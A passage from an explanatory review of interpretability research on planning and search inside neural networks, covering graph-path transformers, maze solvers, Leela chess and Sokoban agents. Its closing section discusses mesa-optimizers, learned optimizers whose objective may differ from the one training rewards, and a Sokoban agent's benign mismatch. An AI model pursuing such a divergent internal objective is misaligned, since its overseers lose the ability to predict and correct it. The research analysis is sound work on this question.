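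The distances resemble those in a standard spectral embedding of the line graph, which has a node for every edge of the original graph and connects two nodes if their edges share an endpoint. The embedding uses the normalised Laplacian, $D^{-1/2}(D-A)D^{-1/2}$, where $A$ is the line graph's adjacency matrix and $D$ is the diagonal matrix of its node degrees. The Laplacian's eigenvectors with the smallest nonzero eigenvalues provide coordinates for the edges.

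In a chain of five nodes, A–B–C–D–E, the first of these coordinates is 1 for the edge AB, 0.71 for BC, −0.71 for CD and −1 for DE, up to a common scale. Suppose the path so far ends at B and the target is E, whose only edge is DE. AB is 2 away from DE and BC is 1.71 away, so the method chooses BC and moves to C. There, CD is 0.29 away from DE, so the method moves to D and then to E.

This method never represents the route beyond the next edge. The coordinates depend on the whole graph, but choosing the next edge is like walking towards a landmark. If the network uses this method, it solves a planning problem almost perfectly without look-ahead.

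The evidence for this is weaker than for the backward climb. Distances between edges in a four-head network correlate at 0.92 with those from the construction. A program that uses the construction directly finds a shortest path in 99.32% of cases, close to the network's accuracy. But two methods that are both right more than 99% of the time will agree on most graphs however they work, so comparing their mistakes would be more informative. The program also appears to have an advantage, because the researchers increased the number of coordinates for graphs where one was not enough. They didn't test whether moving an edge in the network's space changed the network's choice.

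They did successfully predict that the network would need more than one dimension per edge. A graph with 10 nodes can have 45 edges, and networks with 64 dimensions learned the task while one with 32 did not. When they limited the graphs to at most 15 or 25 edges, the network with 32 dimensions could learn the task, but with a limit of 35 it could not. Smaller networks generally fail at larger tasks, but this failure appeared in the range they had predicted.

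### Learning to start at the end

*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that a network may fail to learn a backward step it could easily represent. The experiments used star graphs, in which several paths lead away from a central start node and only one ends at the goal. With two paths of five nodes each, networks trained as usual to predict the next token stayed at 50% accuracy however much data they had. Networks trained to predict the next two tokens reached 100% with 500,000 examples. Both kinds produced one token at a time when tested, so the second kind had no extra time to compute.

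Part of the reason is a shortcut that Bachmann and Nagarajan described in 2024. During training, the network sees the correct path up to the token it has to predict. In a star graph, every node after the start has only one outgoing edge, so the network has to plan only the first step and can predict each later node by following the edge from the previous one.

But the shortcut can't be the whole explanation. Huang and colleagues also used binary trees, which have a fork at every step, and multi-token training still did better in most settings, though next-token training improved with more data. That improvement fits the success of Brinkmann and colleagues' network, which learned from next-token prediction on trees. Saparov and colleagues avoided the shortcut by asking only for the first step.

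To study the mechanism, Huang and colleagues simplified the task to two paths of three nodes and the network to two layers. In one of their examples, the edges are 3 → 7, 6 → 0, 7 → 2 and 3 → 6. The input ends with the goal, 0, followed by the start, 3. The network has to choose between 7 and 6.

After multi-token training, the first layer copies the preceding token into the two positions that matter here. The last token, 3, receives the goal, 0, and the 0 in the edge 6 → 0 receives 6. In the second layer, the last token attends to that 0 in the edge list and copies the 6 stored there, which is the right answer. Brinkmann and colleagues' network begins its climb in essentially the same way.

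In the simplified network, the extra prediction helps by quickly teaching the first layer to copy the preceding token. The output that predicts the second token reads only the first layer, and its correct answer is the goal, which always comes just before the last token. Once the first layer has learned to copy, the second layer only has to learn how to match nodes.

With next-token training, the first layer gets its training signal only through the second, which initially averages over all positions. The correct answer, 6, is somewhere in the edge list but never just before the last token. Training therefore pushes the first layer's attention away from the token it needs to copy, even though the network can represent the solution.

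Huang and colleagues prove this for a network with many weights fixed, and for multi-token training they assume that the layers learn one after the other. They also find similar attention patterns in a standard eight-layer transformer trained on star graphs with five paths, so the mechanism is probably not just a product of the simplifications. They don't prove anything about general graphs.

### Depth-first search, one written step at a time

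Within a single pass, none of these networks abandons one branch and returns to try another. But a transformer can learn to backtrack if it writes down its steps. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) prove that a two-layer transformer can carry out depth-first search on any directed graph of a given size, and that training can produce this behaviour under certain conditions.

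In their network, the first layer again copies information from the preceding token. The second layer has two attention heads. One gives a high score to the current node's neighbours and cancels the score of any that already appear in the written steps. The other gives a lower score to the node the search came from. The network therefore moves to an unvisited neighbour if one remains, and otherwise goes back. The written steps record where the search has been, which a single pass would have to keep in its activations.

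Ma and Sojoudi's proof of learning starts from a network with much of the solution already in place. They fix the first layer and part of the second, choose the starting values of the remaining weights, and train on relabelled copies of one small graph. In their experiments, the trained network generalises to random graphs with 16 vertices. Saparov and colleagues found the same task increasingly difficult on larger graphs, but they trained whole networks from random weights, so the two results are compatible.

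Ma and Sojoudi also show that a transformer can use additional layers to help choose each step it writes, by checking which neighbours are within reach of the goal. With $k \ge 3$ layers, the check extends $1 + 2^{k-3}$ edges from the current node, which is 9 edges for six layers and 17 for seven. Each additional layer doubles the reach of the stored sets, much as in path merging. They prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them.

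A transformer can therefore search sequentially, and the parallel methods are a finding about the other networks, not about transformers in general. The networks that climb trees and merge sets had to give each answer after a fixed number of layers, and their training rewarded correct answers but not the steps of a search.

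## Mazes and graphs solved with many paths held at once

A network can process a whole maze in parallel while considering only one route. It might store a map of the walls and openings, then trace a single route. To show that a network holds several paths at once, researchers would have to find at least two routes, or the squares that two routes have reached, in its activations at the same moment. Most of the evidence from maze-solving networks does not meet this standard. The best evidence comes from transformers that solve graph problems using "continuous thoughts", vectors that they feed back into their own input instead of words.

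### A map of the maze in one token

In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on mazes written as text. Each square of the grid has its own token, but the tokens don't show which squares are close together, so the network has to learn this. The input lists the openings between neighbouring squares in random order, then gives the start and the target. The network has to continue with the squares of the shortest path.

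The larger of the two networks the researchers examined has about 9.6 million parameters and learned from mazes with forks. For each side of each square, they trained a linear probe to predict whether there is a wall. All the probes read the same vector, from the token that marks the start of the path. They are most accurate at layer 2, early in the network, where they are right more than 90% of the time. Some of these answers are easy, because the outer walls are always there. In a full 6 × 6 maze without loops, guessing a wall on every outer side and an opening everywhere else would be right about 65% of the time. The probes do much better, so a single vector contains most of the maze's layout.

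The network doesn't always follow this map. On 6 × 6 mazes it reached the target 99.2% of the time, but only 84.0% of its paths were legal. It therefore reached the target by an illegal route in at least 15% of the mazes, for example by passing through a wall.

In the smaller network, which learned from mazes without forks, the researchers found an attention head in the last layer that they call an adjacency head. It mostly attends to squares one legal step from the current position. Such a head would help the network follow a corridor, but it looks only one step ahead.

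The larger network's performance improved fastest during the periods of training when its map became easier to decode. But some other networks in the study solved mazes well without a map that linear probes could decode. Ivanitskiy and colleagues did not change any activations, so their results can't show that the network uses the map.

### Adding an opening to the map

Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), a team that included some of the same researchers, ran the missing experiment a year later in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*. They studied two six-layer transformers, nicknamed Stan and Terry, which solve 96.6% and 94.3% of their test mazes. The two models differ mainly in how they encode token positions.

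In this text format, a semicolon follows each pair of connected squares. Some attention heads in the first layer copy information about the two squares onto the semicolon, so its vector represents the connection. In Stan, three of the eight heads do this, and they divide the squares between them roughly by chessboard colour. Brinkmann and colleagues' tree network also begins this way.

To separate the individual connections, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that reconstructs the activations after the first layer from a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Terry represents each connection with one feature, while Stan uses two, one specific to the connection and one shared by all connections. Because of this shared feature, changing Stan's activations along a single direction found by a probe would also disturb the other connections,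 which may explain why earlier attempts to edit such maps failed.

The researchers then edited the features. To add an opening, they set its feature to the highest value they had observed at every semicolon, because a connection missing from the input has no semicolon of its own. In one example, they switched on the feature for an opening between two neighbouring squares, and Terry's route changed to go through it, although the input still had a wall there. To remove an opening, they set its feature to zero.

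Adding openings generally worked better than removing them. In Stan, additions worked in 35% of cases and removals never did. But the removals failed because their test mazes had one more connection than Stan had seen in training, and Stan can't solve mazes with inputs longer than those it was trained on. The claim that networks rely more on the presence of a connection than on its absence therefore depends mostly on the results from Terry.

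These edits show that the map influences the route. Both a search program and a program that traced one route without exploring others would need such a map to determine which squares can be reached from the current one.

The added openings could be used to look for competing routes in a network's activations. A connected maze without loops has exactly one route between any two squares. Adding an opening creates a loop, which gives some pairs of squares two routes, and a network that compared them would have to represent both. Spies and colleagues recorded only which route the network produced, and neither they nor Ivanitskiy and colleagues tried to decode two routes from the same activations.

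### Solutions that appear all at once

Image models seem to offer a more direct view, since the route appears in the picture they produce. Medeiros (2026), in *TACIT*, trained a transformer to turn an image of an unsolved maze into the same image with the solution in red. The image changes over several steps. If $x_0$ is the unsolved image and $x_1$ the solved one, the training examples lie on the straight line between them:

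$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

The network has to predict the direction of change, $x_1 - x_0$, from $x_t$ and $t$. To solve a new maze, it starts at $t = 0$, predicts the direction, moves the image a small step in that direction, and repeats until $t = 1$.

Medeiros ran this process in 50 steps on 20 mazes and measured the share of the solution's pixels that had appeared. The share stayed at zero until $t = 0.68$, reached 24.8% at $t = 0.70$ and jumped to 99.6% at $t = 0.72$. In all 20 mazes, the start, middle and end of the path appeared at the same step. Medeiros concludes that the network finds the solution as a whole rather than building it in sequence.

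A simpler explanation is that all path pixels redden at the same rate and cross a detection threshold together. A path pixel changes from white to red, so its green and blue values fall from 1 to 0. If the image moves along a nearly straight line, both values are about $1 - t$ on every path pixel. If the measurement counts a pixel as red once they fall below about 0.3, every part of every path would appear at about $t = 0.7$, as Medeiros observed. A plain cross-fade between the unsolved and solved images would give the same result, and the paper reports no such control. Medeiros also describes a faint pink along the whole route before $t = 0.3$, when the measured share is still zero.

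The network probably works out the route much earlier. Its solutions in 5 steps overlap with the correct path almost as well as those in 100 (0.969 against 0.973 on a scale from 0 to 1). With so few steps, each prediction has to cover a larger part of the process, so the first one probably contains most of the solution already. The network makes this prediction in one pass through its eight layers. Within that pass, the route could grow from one end, from both ends or everywhere at once, and the sequence of images doesn't show which. Each maze also has only one solution, so the images would show one finished route however the network found it.

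### One route per random seed

Video models can choose between several routes. In *Video Models Reason Early*, Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky (2026) tested two general-purpose models, Wan2.2-14B and HunyuanVideo-1.5, on games in which a character must reach a goal without entering forbidden squares. In the main game, an elf must walk to a gift while avoiding holes in a frozen lake. The model receives the first frame and a text prompt, and generates a video of the walk.

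These models start from random noise and remove it gradually, in 40 steps for Wan. At any point, researchers can calculate the model's current estimate of the finished video:

$$\hat{x}_0 = x_t - t\,v$$

Here $x_t$ is the noisy video, $v$ is the direction of change the model predicts, and $t$ runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (the finished video). The early estimates are blurry, but the elf's movements are often visible in them.

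Newman and colleagues measured the movement in each square partway through generation and compared it with the movement in the finished video. On 163 mazes of 4 × 4 squares, the similarity was 93% after 5 of Wan's 40 steps and nearly perfect after 10. The remaining steps mostly sharpened the picture. The measure adds up movement over the whole video, so it shows which squares the elf visits but not in what order.

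The researchers also tested how fixed the route was by adding noise back to a partly finished video and letting the model continue. The new routes differed from the original by at most 25% on the researchers' measure, compared with 68% for videos started from different random noise, so the initial noise largely determines the route.

This is evidence that the model chooses a route early. If it compares several routes, it does so within the first few steps. The published measurements only compare an estimate with the final result, so they don't show whether the earliest estimates contain several faint routes. Even finding faint routes there would be ambiguous, because a model tends to predict an average of the likely outcomes for an uncertain pixel.

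Newman and colleagues use the model's early choice of route to add a search outside the model. Their program starts many videos, stops each after a few steps, scores the visible route and finishes only the most promising ones. With a budget of 400 steps, it can try 73 starting points and finish one video, but only 10 if it finishes every video. On 6 × 6 mazes, finishing the best two candidates raised the success rate from 43.6% to 55.1% at this budget. Each candidate comes from a separate run of the model, and the scoring requires the positions of the elf, the goal and the obstacles.

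The method's success rate drops sharply when the route is longer than 10 to 12 moves, while the number of obstacles has almost no effect. When the route is too long to fit in the video, the model sometimes moves the gift closer to the elf or puts a second elf next to the gift. For solutions of 10 to 13 moves, the researchers raised the success rate from 16.4% to 67.3% by generating several videos in a row, each starting from the last frame of the previous one.

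### Mazes solved in words

Language models that accept images can write out intermediate steps before they answer. Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *From Pixels to BFS*, tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba on pictures of mazes in March and April 2026. The models had to give the exact shortest path or recognise that no path existed.

The models' results depended heavily on how much they could write before answering. GPT-5.5 solved 15 of 100 mazes with its reasoning switched off, 92 with a low reasoning setting and 96 with a medium one. Without reasoning, it solved all 8 mazes that were empty or nearly empty, but only 2 of the 15 where walls filled a quarter of the grid. It could evidently read the picture, so its difficulty was in planning a route without writing anything down.

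In their written steps, Anthropic's Claude models first transcribe the picture as rows of walls and open squares. They then try a path through this text, go back when they reach a wall, try another path and compare the lengths. Rodríguez Salgado calls this breadth-first search in prose, but the example in the paper looks more like trial and error with backtracking, since the model follows one path at a time. For models whose reasoning is hidden, the evidence is less direct and comes mainly from their token counts.

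Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 6 mazes when given pictures and 80 when given correct text grids instead. Claude Opus 4.7 improved from 31 to 90 with the same change. Most of their errors on pictures therefore came from misreading the maze. When Rodríguez Salgado told Sonnet 4.6 to trace the path visually and not convert the maze into text, it still listed the squares row by row.

Longer mazes are a problem for this approach because every attempted path takes up space. On ten 20 × 20 mazes, GPT-5.5 recognised all three that had no solution, but solved only one of the seven solvable mazes. On two of the other six, it reached its output limit before it finished.

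In a written search like this, the alternatives are easy to see but appear one at a time. Each word commits the model to one square, and the model has to write more words to return to a square it skipped.

### Feeding back a vector instead of a word

A language model normally turns its final vector into probabilities for the next token, picks one token and adds it to the input. Everything else in the vector is lost at that position. In 2024, Hao and colleagues introduced an alternative called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". The model adds the final vector itself to the input without picking a token. After several such steps, it returns to producing words.

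In *Reasoning by Superposition*, Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) prove that this vector can hold many branches of a search. The input lists the edges of a directed graph, then two candidate vertices and a root. Exactly one candidate can be reached from the root, and the task is to decide which.

In their construction, each vertex $v$ has a vector $u_v$ of length 1, and these vectors are all at right angles to one another. Let $V_c$ be the set of vertices that are within $c$ steps of the root. The continuous thought after $c$ steps is

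$$t_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}}\sum_{v \in V_c} u_v$$

where $|V_c|$ is the number of vertices in the set. The sum contains each reached vertex once, and dividing by the square root keeps the length of the vector at 1. Because the vertex vectors are at right angles, the dot product of $t_c$ with $u_v$ is positive if $v$ is in the set and zero if it isn't. The authors call this sum a superposition, a term they borrow from quantum mechanics, though the computation is ordinary arithmetic.

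A transformer with two layers is enough to get from one thought to the next:

1. In the first layer, attention copies the two ends of each edge onto a token that marks the edge.
2. In the second layer, the current thought attends to every edge whose starting vertex it contains, and adds the vertices at the other ends.
3. A feed-forward network removes vertices with very small weights, which are noise from the attention, and gives all the others the same weight. The result is then scaled back to length 1.

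### A graph with seven edges

Suppose the edges are r → a, r → b, a → c, b → c, b → d, d → e and f → g. The root is r, and the candidates are e and g.

| Thought | Vertices it contains | Weight of each | Dot product with e | Dot product with g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | r | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | r, a, b | 0.58 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | r, a, b, c, d | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | r, a, b, c, d, e | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0 |

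To get from thought 1 to thought 2, the network attends to the five edges that start at r, a or b, which lead to a, b, c (twice) and d. The edges d → e and f → g get almost no attention, because the thought doesn't yet contain d and never contains f. After three steps, the thought contains e but not g, so the network answers e.

A model that writes one vertex at a time might go from r to a and c, find that c is a dead end, return through a to r and then go through b and d to e. This takes seven steps, or three if the model happens to choose b first. The continuous thought always needs three because it follows both branches from r.

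The vector stores which vertices the search has reached, but not how it reached them. Two edges lead to c, so c initially receives a double contribution, which the feed-forward network reduces to the same weight as the others. Thought 2 would therefore be the same without the edge a → c. Thought 2 holds the ends of several paths at once, and recovering the paths would require a separate calculation, for example from the earlier thoughts and the list of edges.

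This is still textbook breadth-first search, since each new thought extends every branch by one step. The only small difference is that the vector, unlike a frontier, also keeps vertices the network has already expanded, which it harmlessly expands again each time. Path merging, by contrast, can double its reach in each layer.

### Counting the steps

Zhu and colleagues' construction needs at most about $D$ thoughts, where $D$ is the graph's diameter, the greatest distance, in edges, from any vertex to another it can reach. For fixed-depth transformers that write ordinary tokens, the best result they knew of needs on the order of $n^2$ steps for $n$ vertices. With 1,000 vertices and a diameter of 10, this would be about 10 thoughts compared with roughly a million tokens, ignoring constant factors.

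The comparison is between two methods known to work, and nobody had proved that a method using written steps needs so many. Zhu and colleagues list such a proof as future work. Ma and Sojoudi later published a depth-first construction that appears to narrow the gap considerably. A depth-first search enters each vertex at most once and backtracks from it at most once, so it should need at most about $2n$ written steps, or 2,000 in this example. In a graph that is one long chain, $D$ is almost as large as $n$, so continuous thoughts would have little advantage.

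The count also leaves out the work done in each step. An ordinary breadth-first search program reads each reachable edge once, while the transformer compares its thought with every edge at every step. In the seven-edge graph, the transformer makes 21 comparisons, but the program would read only 6 edges. The transformer saves time by making all of a step's comparisons in parallel.

The proof allows the dimension of the vectors to grow with the vocabulary, so every vertex can have its own direction. The weight of each vertex shrinks as the set grows, to 0.1 for 100 vertices and about 0.03 for 1,000. In a network with fewer dimensions, the directions would have to overlap, making it harder to tell a reached vertex from noise.

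### What the trained networks do

The proof shows that suitable weights exist. To see what training produces, Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with continuous thoughts on problems whose solutions take three or four steps. In the first stage of training, the network has one continuous thought before it must name the first vertex on the correct path. In the second, it has two thoughts before it must name the second vertex, and so on. This training does not directly reward the network for keeping track of other branches.

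The trained network is nearly always right. A two-layer transformer solves only about 75% of the problems, whether it writes its steps as tokens or answers immediately, and guessing would solve half. A 12-layer transformer that writes its steps solves 83%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to written steps because the training examples show only the correct path. A network that writes its steps therefore has to guess the right branch at each fork and has seen no examples of backtracking. One trained to write out a full depth-first search would be a stronger baseline.

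The trained network's internals resemble the construction. In the first layer, the token that marks an edge attends almost entirely to the edge's two ends. For the second layer, the researchers measured the total attention, across all heads, that each edge receives while the network produces a thought.

| Edges, by starting vertex | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet reached | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
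| Reached | 2.12 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Reached, on the frontier | 2.12 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| On the frontier, and part of the correct path | 2.54 | 1.72 | 1.67 | 2.23 |

Each row after the second is a subset of the row above it. Edges from reached vertices get more attention than other edges at every step, as the construction requires. The thoughts' similarity to vertex vectors follows the same order, rising from unreached vertices to reached ones, then to those on the frontier, and then to those on the correct path.

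This is good evidence that the network keeps several branches in one vector, including branches that don't lead to the answer. It also shows that the trained network differs from the proof, in which every reached vertex has the same weight. At step 4, an edge on the correct path gets over three times as much attention as the average frontier edge. The network seems to narrow its search as it goes, like a program that explores the most promising branches first.

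To test whether this preference came from training on correct paths, Zhu and colleagues trained another network to name a random vertex from the frontier at each stage. It also became nearly perfect, and its thoughts still favoured the correct path. The researchers do not explain why. The network may work backwards from the two candidates, which are available to it throughout because they come before the first thought in the input.

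The measurements of attention and similarity are correlational. A stronger test would subtract one frontier vertex from a thought and check whether the vertices beyond it are missing from the next thought. The problems are short, so the results cover about four steps of expansion, while the proof covers graphs of any diameter if the input stays within a fixed maximum length.

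## What is lost when each mechanism is called "search"

A network with continuous thoughts extends every branch of a graph one step at a time, so calling this breadth-first search gives readers roughly the right idea of its behaviour. "Search" is a less reliable description of Leela, the Sokoban agents and the transformers that merge paths. Each has some of the seven properties of tree search from the Pacman example, but not the same ones.

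In the table below, "shown" means that experiments or an analysis of the weights support the property. "Shown absent" means that the network's design rules the property out or that the traced mechanism works without it. In the second case, an untraced part of the network might still have the property. "Untested" includes properties with only informal or ambiguous tests. The last column covers the networks of Saparov and colleagues.

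| Property | Leela | Sokoban agents | Path-merging transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate future states | Untested | Shown absent: directions on squares, no future boards | Shown: vertices, kept in sets |
| 2. A rule that generates them | Untested | Shown for moving one box, not for whole boards | Shown: joining sets, starting from the listed edges |
| 3. Several alternatives | Shown for two lines | Shown for competing routes of one box | Shown for all branches at once |
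| 4. Evaluation of later states | Untested | Shown only for whether a route is blocked | Shown only for whether the goal is within reach |
| 5. Values passed back and compared | Untested | Shown for the strength of arrows, not for cost | Untested, and the task has no costs to compare |
| 6. More computation buys more states | Shown absent: one pass through 15 layers | Shown, as longer and better routes | Shown absent: a fixed number of layers |
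| 7. An action that follows the result | Shown, but late layers can override it | Shown, mainly for pushing boxes | Shown |

Most of the properties in the Leela column are untested, so calling Leela's look-ahead a search is a guess that could still be right. In the Sokoban column, most of the properties are present but weaker than they would be in a search program.

The answer in the top row depends heavily on the task. A state in a graph problem is one vertex, and Saparov and colleagues' largest graphs had 41 of them. A state in Sokoban is a whole board. Even an empty 8 × 8 room with four boxes has about 38 million possible boards, because the agent can stand on any of 64 squares and the boxes can occupy any four of the other 63 (64 × 595,665). A search program needs to store only the boards it reaches, which can still be a great many, while the agent's map needs only a few labels for each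 of 64 squares.

### What a reader would wrongly expect of Leela

Leela treats its candidate lines unevenly, which a reader told only that it "searches" would not expect. Minimax applies the same rules to every line, wherever the pieces land. In Leela, the influence of a future move depends on details such as whether the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the move before it. The evidence that Leela looks ahead along a second line comes from a small, heavily selected set of positions, and nobody has shown that it compares the outcomes of the two lines.

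Leela's look-ahead is "highly context-dependent", as the abstract of Cruz's paper puts it, but the word "search" would also lead a reader to expect Leela to look equally far ahead in every position, as a program with a fixed search depth does. The same abstract could encourage this expectation, because it mentions "information about board states up to seven moves ahead". Cruz's experiments concern the squares on which moves land rather than whole board states, and the signal for the 7th move is barely above the baseline.

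Third, Leela doesn't always play a mate in two when one is available, though the word "search" suggests that it would. A program that examines every line three moves deep, counting both players' moves, can't miss one. Leela can rank the mating move first at an intermediate layer and still play something else. By Sandmann and colleagues' figures, roughly 2,000 of the puzzles in which Leela drops the correct move in this way are mates in two.

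This last mistake would matter to someone trying to repair the network. When a search program misses a short mate, it probably stopped too early or has a bug, so one would give it more time or check its rules. In many of Leela's failures, the network already has information that supports the mating move, and weakening the preference for safe moves in its later layers is enough to restore it.

### What a reader would wrongly expect of the Sokoban agents

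The mechanism researchers have traced in the Sokoban network extends routes from boxes and targets. It does not generate a sequence of future boards, each one push or step after another, as the word "search" would suggest. Bush and colleagues give examples in which the network still forms plans for the boxes after the researchers have removed the agent from the board. A tree search could not go beyond the starting board in these cases, because without an agent there are no legal moves and so no successor states.

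The number of boards that a search program has to examine is also a poor guide to how much thinking time the network needs.

The agent can choose the longer of two plans, although readers would probably also expect it to compare their total lengths and choose the shorter. Taufeeque and colleagues found this by writing two unfinished routes for a box into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each needing only two more arrows. Both routes reached the target, and the network chose the longer one because its arrows were stronger. When the longer route needed three more arrows and the shorter one still needed two, the network chose the shorter one.

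Taufeeque and colleagues report a penalty of 0.1 per step, so six extra pushes reduce the agent's reward by 0.6, before counting any difference in walking. An agent that compared the routes' total penalties would probably have chosen the shorter one both times. The result also means that "the first route to connect wins" is only approximately true, because when two routes connect at the same time, the choice depends on the strength of their arrows.

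### What a reader would wrongly expect of path merging

A search program visits states in some order, which often reveals a lot about the program, such as which branch it tried first or how long it spent on a dead end. The path-merging transformers work on all branches at once, so there is no first branch or time spent on a dead end to find.

The more serious mistake is to expect these networks to handle a deeper graph by taking more steps, because they can't run their layers again before they answer. A breadth-first search can go deeper if it has enough time and memory, but these networks fail on graphs not much deeper than the ones they were trained on.

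The word "search" can also lead readers to underestimate these networks, if they imagine them following one edge per layer instead of joining whole stretches of path.

### The case for the word

People who describe a network usually want to know what it will do and how they could change it. If a description tells them both correctly, it may not matter much that the network stores arrows instead of boards. Bush and colleagues' definition of planning takes this approach, since it requires only that an agent form plans, evaluate their consequences and act on them.

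Bush and colleagues argue that their definition of planning stays close to established usage in three fields. In classical AI, planning means looking for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to a goal. In neuroscience, Mattar and Lengyel define it as selecting actions according to how desirable their outcomes are. In reinforcement learning, planning usually requires the agent to consult a model of the world, and Bush and colleagues drop only the requirement that this model be explicit. Their definition doesn't cover background planning, the use of a model during training to improve an agent's later behaviour.

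This broad notion of planning correctly predicts several things about the Sokoban agent. Extra computation helps the agent, and writing part of a new route into its plan often changes what it does. In Bush and colleagues' examples, the agent also forms a new route when a wall appears across the planned one.

The prediction about computation also holds in two other agents, one with nine layers and one tick, the other with one layer and nine ticks. Both solve more medium-difficulty levels when they get five steps to think. The gain is only 0.8% in the one-layer agent, however, so the definition correctly predicts an improvement but not its size. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a different kind of network that plays Sokoban, and in a DRC agent that plays a small version of Pacman. They leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

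Their case is weakest on evaluation, because an agent could replace a blocked route without predicting its consequences. Taufeeque and colleagues' later work on negative values supplies some of the missing evidence. Besides their constructed level, they examined cases, drawn from 512 levels, in which an arrow lost more than half its strength in one step after a neighbouring square had turned negative. Making the neighbour's value positive stopped the arrow from fading in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones.

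The researchers attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative values in the short-term channels, such as suppressing competing directions. An obstacle further along a route can therefore weaken the arrows that lead to it, so a predicted consequence does affect the plan. This is evaluation in a narrow sense, since it covers whether a route works but not how long it is.

Taufeeque and colleagues also defend the comparison with search more directly. They say a search algorithm needs a representation of states, a transition model, a heuristic for choosing which state to expand next, and a value function for choosing the final plan, and they argue that parts of the Sokoban network correspond to all four.

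The comparison is weakest for the third component, the rule for choosing what to expand next. A\*, chess engines and Monte Carlo tree search each use a different rule. The network doesn't need one, because a convolution extends every route at every tick. Its closest equivalent is probably that it extends straight stretches more strongly than turns.

### Searching without planning, and planning without searching

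The seven properties and Bush and colleagues' definition rank the networks differently. The path-merging transformers store sets of states that cover many alternatives, but these sets don't record a sequence of actions. The Sokoban agent represents routes it can follow but doesn't represent future boards. If one has to distinguish searching from planning, the transformers are closer to searching and the Sokoban agent is closer to planning.

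Bush and colleagues make a similar distinction. They describe the task of Brinkmann and colleagues' tree-climbing network as a much simpler form of reasoning than planning in their sense, and say that the Leela study found look-ahead but did not investigate a wider capacity to plan.

Leela is hard to classify under their definition. It represents a future move, and disrupting that representation lowers the score of the current move, so its choice depends on something like a short plan. But nobody has shown that the network predicts the position after that future move, or that it would reject the move if the resulting position were bad.

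### Why Jenner prefers "look-ahead"

Jenner and colleagues avoid calling Leela's mechanism a search, and in their abstract they limit even the weaker claim of look-ahead to "certain board states". Jenner told Filan that they chose their definition of look-ahead mainly because it described what they could show Leela doing, not because they had worked out which kinds of internal search might be dangerous.

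Jenner has described how a network could look ahead without searching in the usual sense. It might consider one promising line and, if that line turned out badly, fall back on a move that seemed safe. It would use future moves to make its decision but never compare two lines. He strongly suspects that Leela sometimes compares lines, but he doesn't count this among the paper's results.

In some puzzles, Leela abandons a winning sacrifice for a quiet move. That looks a little like this fallback, except that the promising line works. These puzzles are a reason to keep the distinction, because a network can contain useful information about one line and still choose its move for other reasons.

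Even "look-ahead" can mislead if readers take it to mean a process that is active only in hard positions. Jenner suspects that it is always running in Leela to some extent, because it is probably hard for a network to turn a circuit off completely. He also warned Filan that chess gives unusually clean results. Planning inside a language model, if it exists, might look quite different.

### What "only heuristics" leaves out

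Saying that these networks have only heuristics, as a sceptic might, avoids the false predictions that follow from calling them "search", but gives no reason to expect some of the most surprising results.

In the knight puzzle, for example, the label "search" gives no reason to examine h4, or to expect a single attention entry between h4 and g6 to matter so much. In Sokoban, the label doesn't explain why the agent needs more thinking time for longer corridors, or why it completes a route after researchers write in the first arrow.

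Describing Leela as "only heuristics" would also suggest the wrong fix for many of its mistakes. Training on more examples would be the natural fix if the network had never learned to recognise a sacrifice, but in some of these puzzles it has already used the future move to rank the sacrifice first, and the problem comes later.

"Only heuristics" does seem to describe some networks that solve planning problems. If Cohen and colleagues' shortest-path transformers work as proposed, they never represent the route beyond the next edge. The label is useful for such networks, but it stops being useful if it also covers every mechanism that falls short of a tree search.

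Stored patterns that span several moves are hard to classify. A network might recognise one particular arrangement of king, queen and rook, any rook mate along the edge of the board, or mates by many different pieces. The more broadly a pattern applies, the harder it is to distinguish from a general procedure for looking ahead. Leela's shared attention heads suggest that the network is somewhere between recognising single arrangements and using a general procedure, and calling it either "search" or "heuristics" hides this.

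### From "search" to "mesa-optimizer"

Calling a mechanism "search" also affects whether a network counts as an "optimizer", a more contested term. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. Training is itself a form of optimization, and an optimizer that it produces is called a mesa-optimizer. One of the paper's main concerns is that a mesa-optimizer's objective might differ from the one that training rewards.

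Taufeeque and colleagues say their work shows conclusively that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. They describe a mesa-optimizer loosely, as an AI that learns to pursue goals through internal reasoning. In 2023, von Oswald and colleagues argued that some transformers are mesa-optimizers because they carry out linear regression on examples in their input. Taufeeque and colleagues reply that this isn't agentic behaviour, whereas their network chooses actions in an environment.

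The paper supports its claim by pointing to the network's planning process and to what it calls the learned value function, the strength of the arrows. It also cites a mismatch with the training reward, which penalises every step, whereas the arrows don't record a plan's length. The paper describes this mismatch as benign and presents the network as a "model organism", a simple example in which to study the phenomenon. The more cautious 2026 version still includes the claim.

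Under the 2019 definition, the network would need a set of candidates, an explicit objective, and a way of using that objective to choose among the candidates. There is good evidence that it has candidates, because it can hold two routes for the same box, and the definition doesn't require them to form a tree.

It is much less clear that the network represents an objective. Some of its channels mark the targets, and routes grow backwards from them, so the aim of getting boxes onto targets shapes its plans. But this aim could be built into the filters without the network representing it as a goal. Researchers could switch on the target channels at an ordinary square and see whether the network plans a route there. If it did, that would show they can change the destination, but not that the network represents an objective. The path-merging transformers also accept any destination, since it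 is part of their input, and a system can do that without having an objective of its own.

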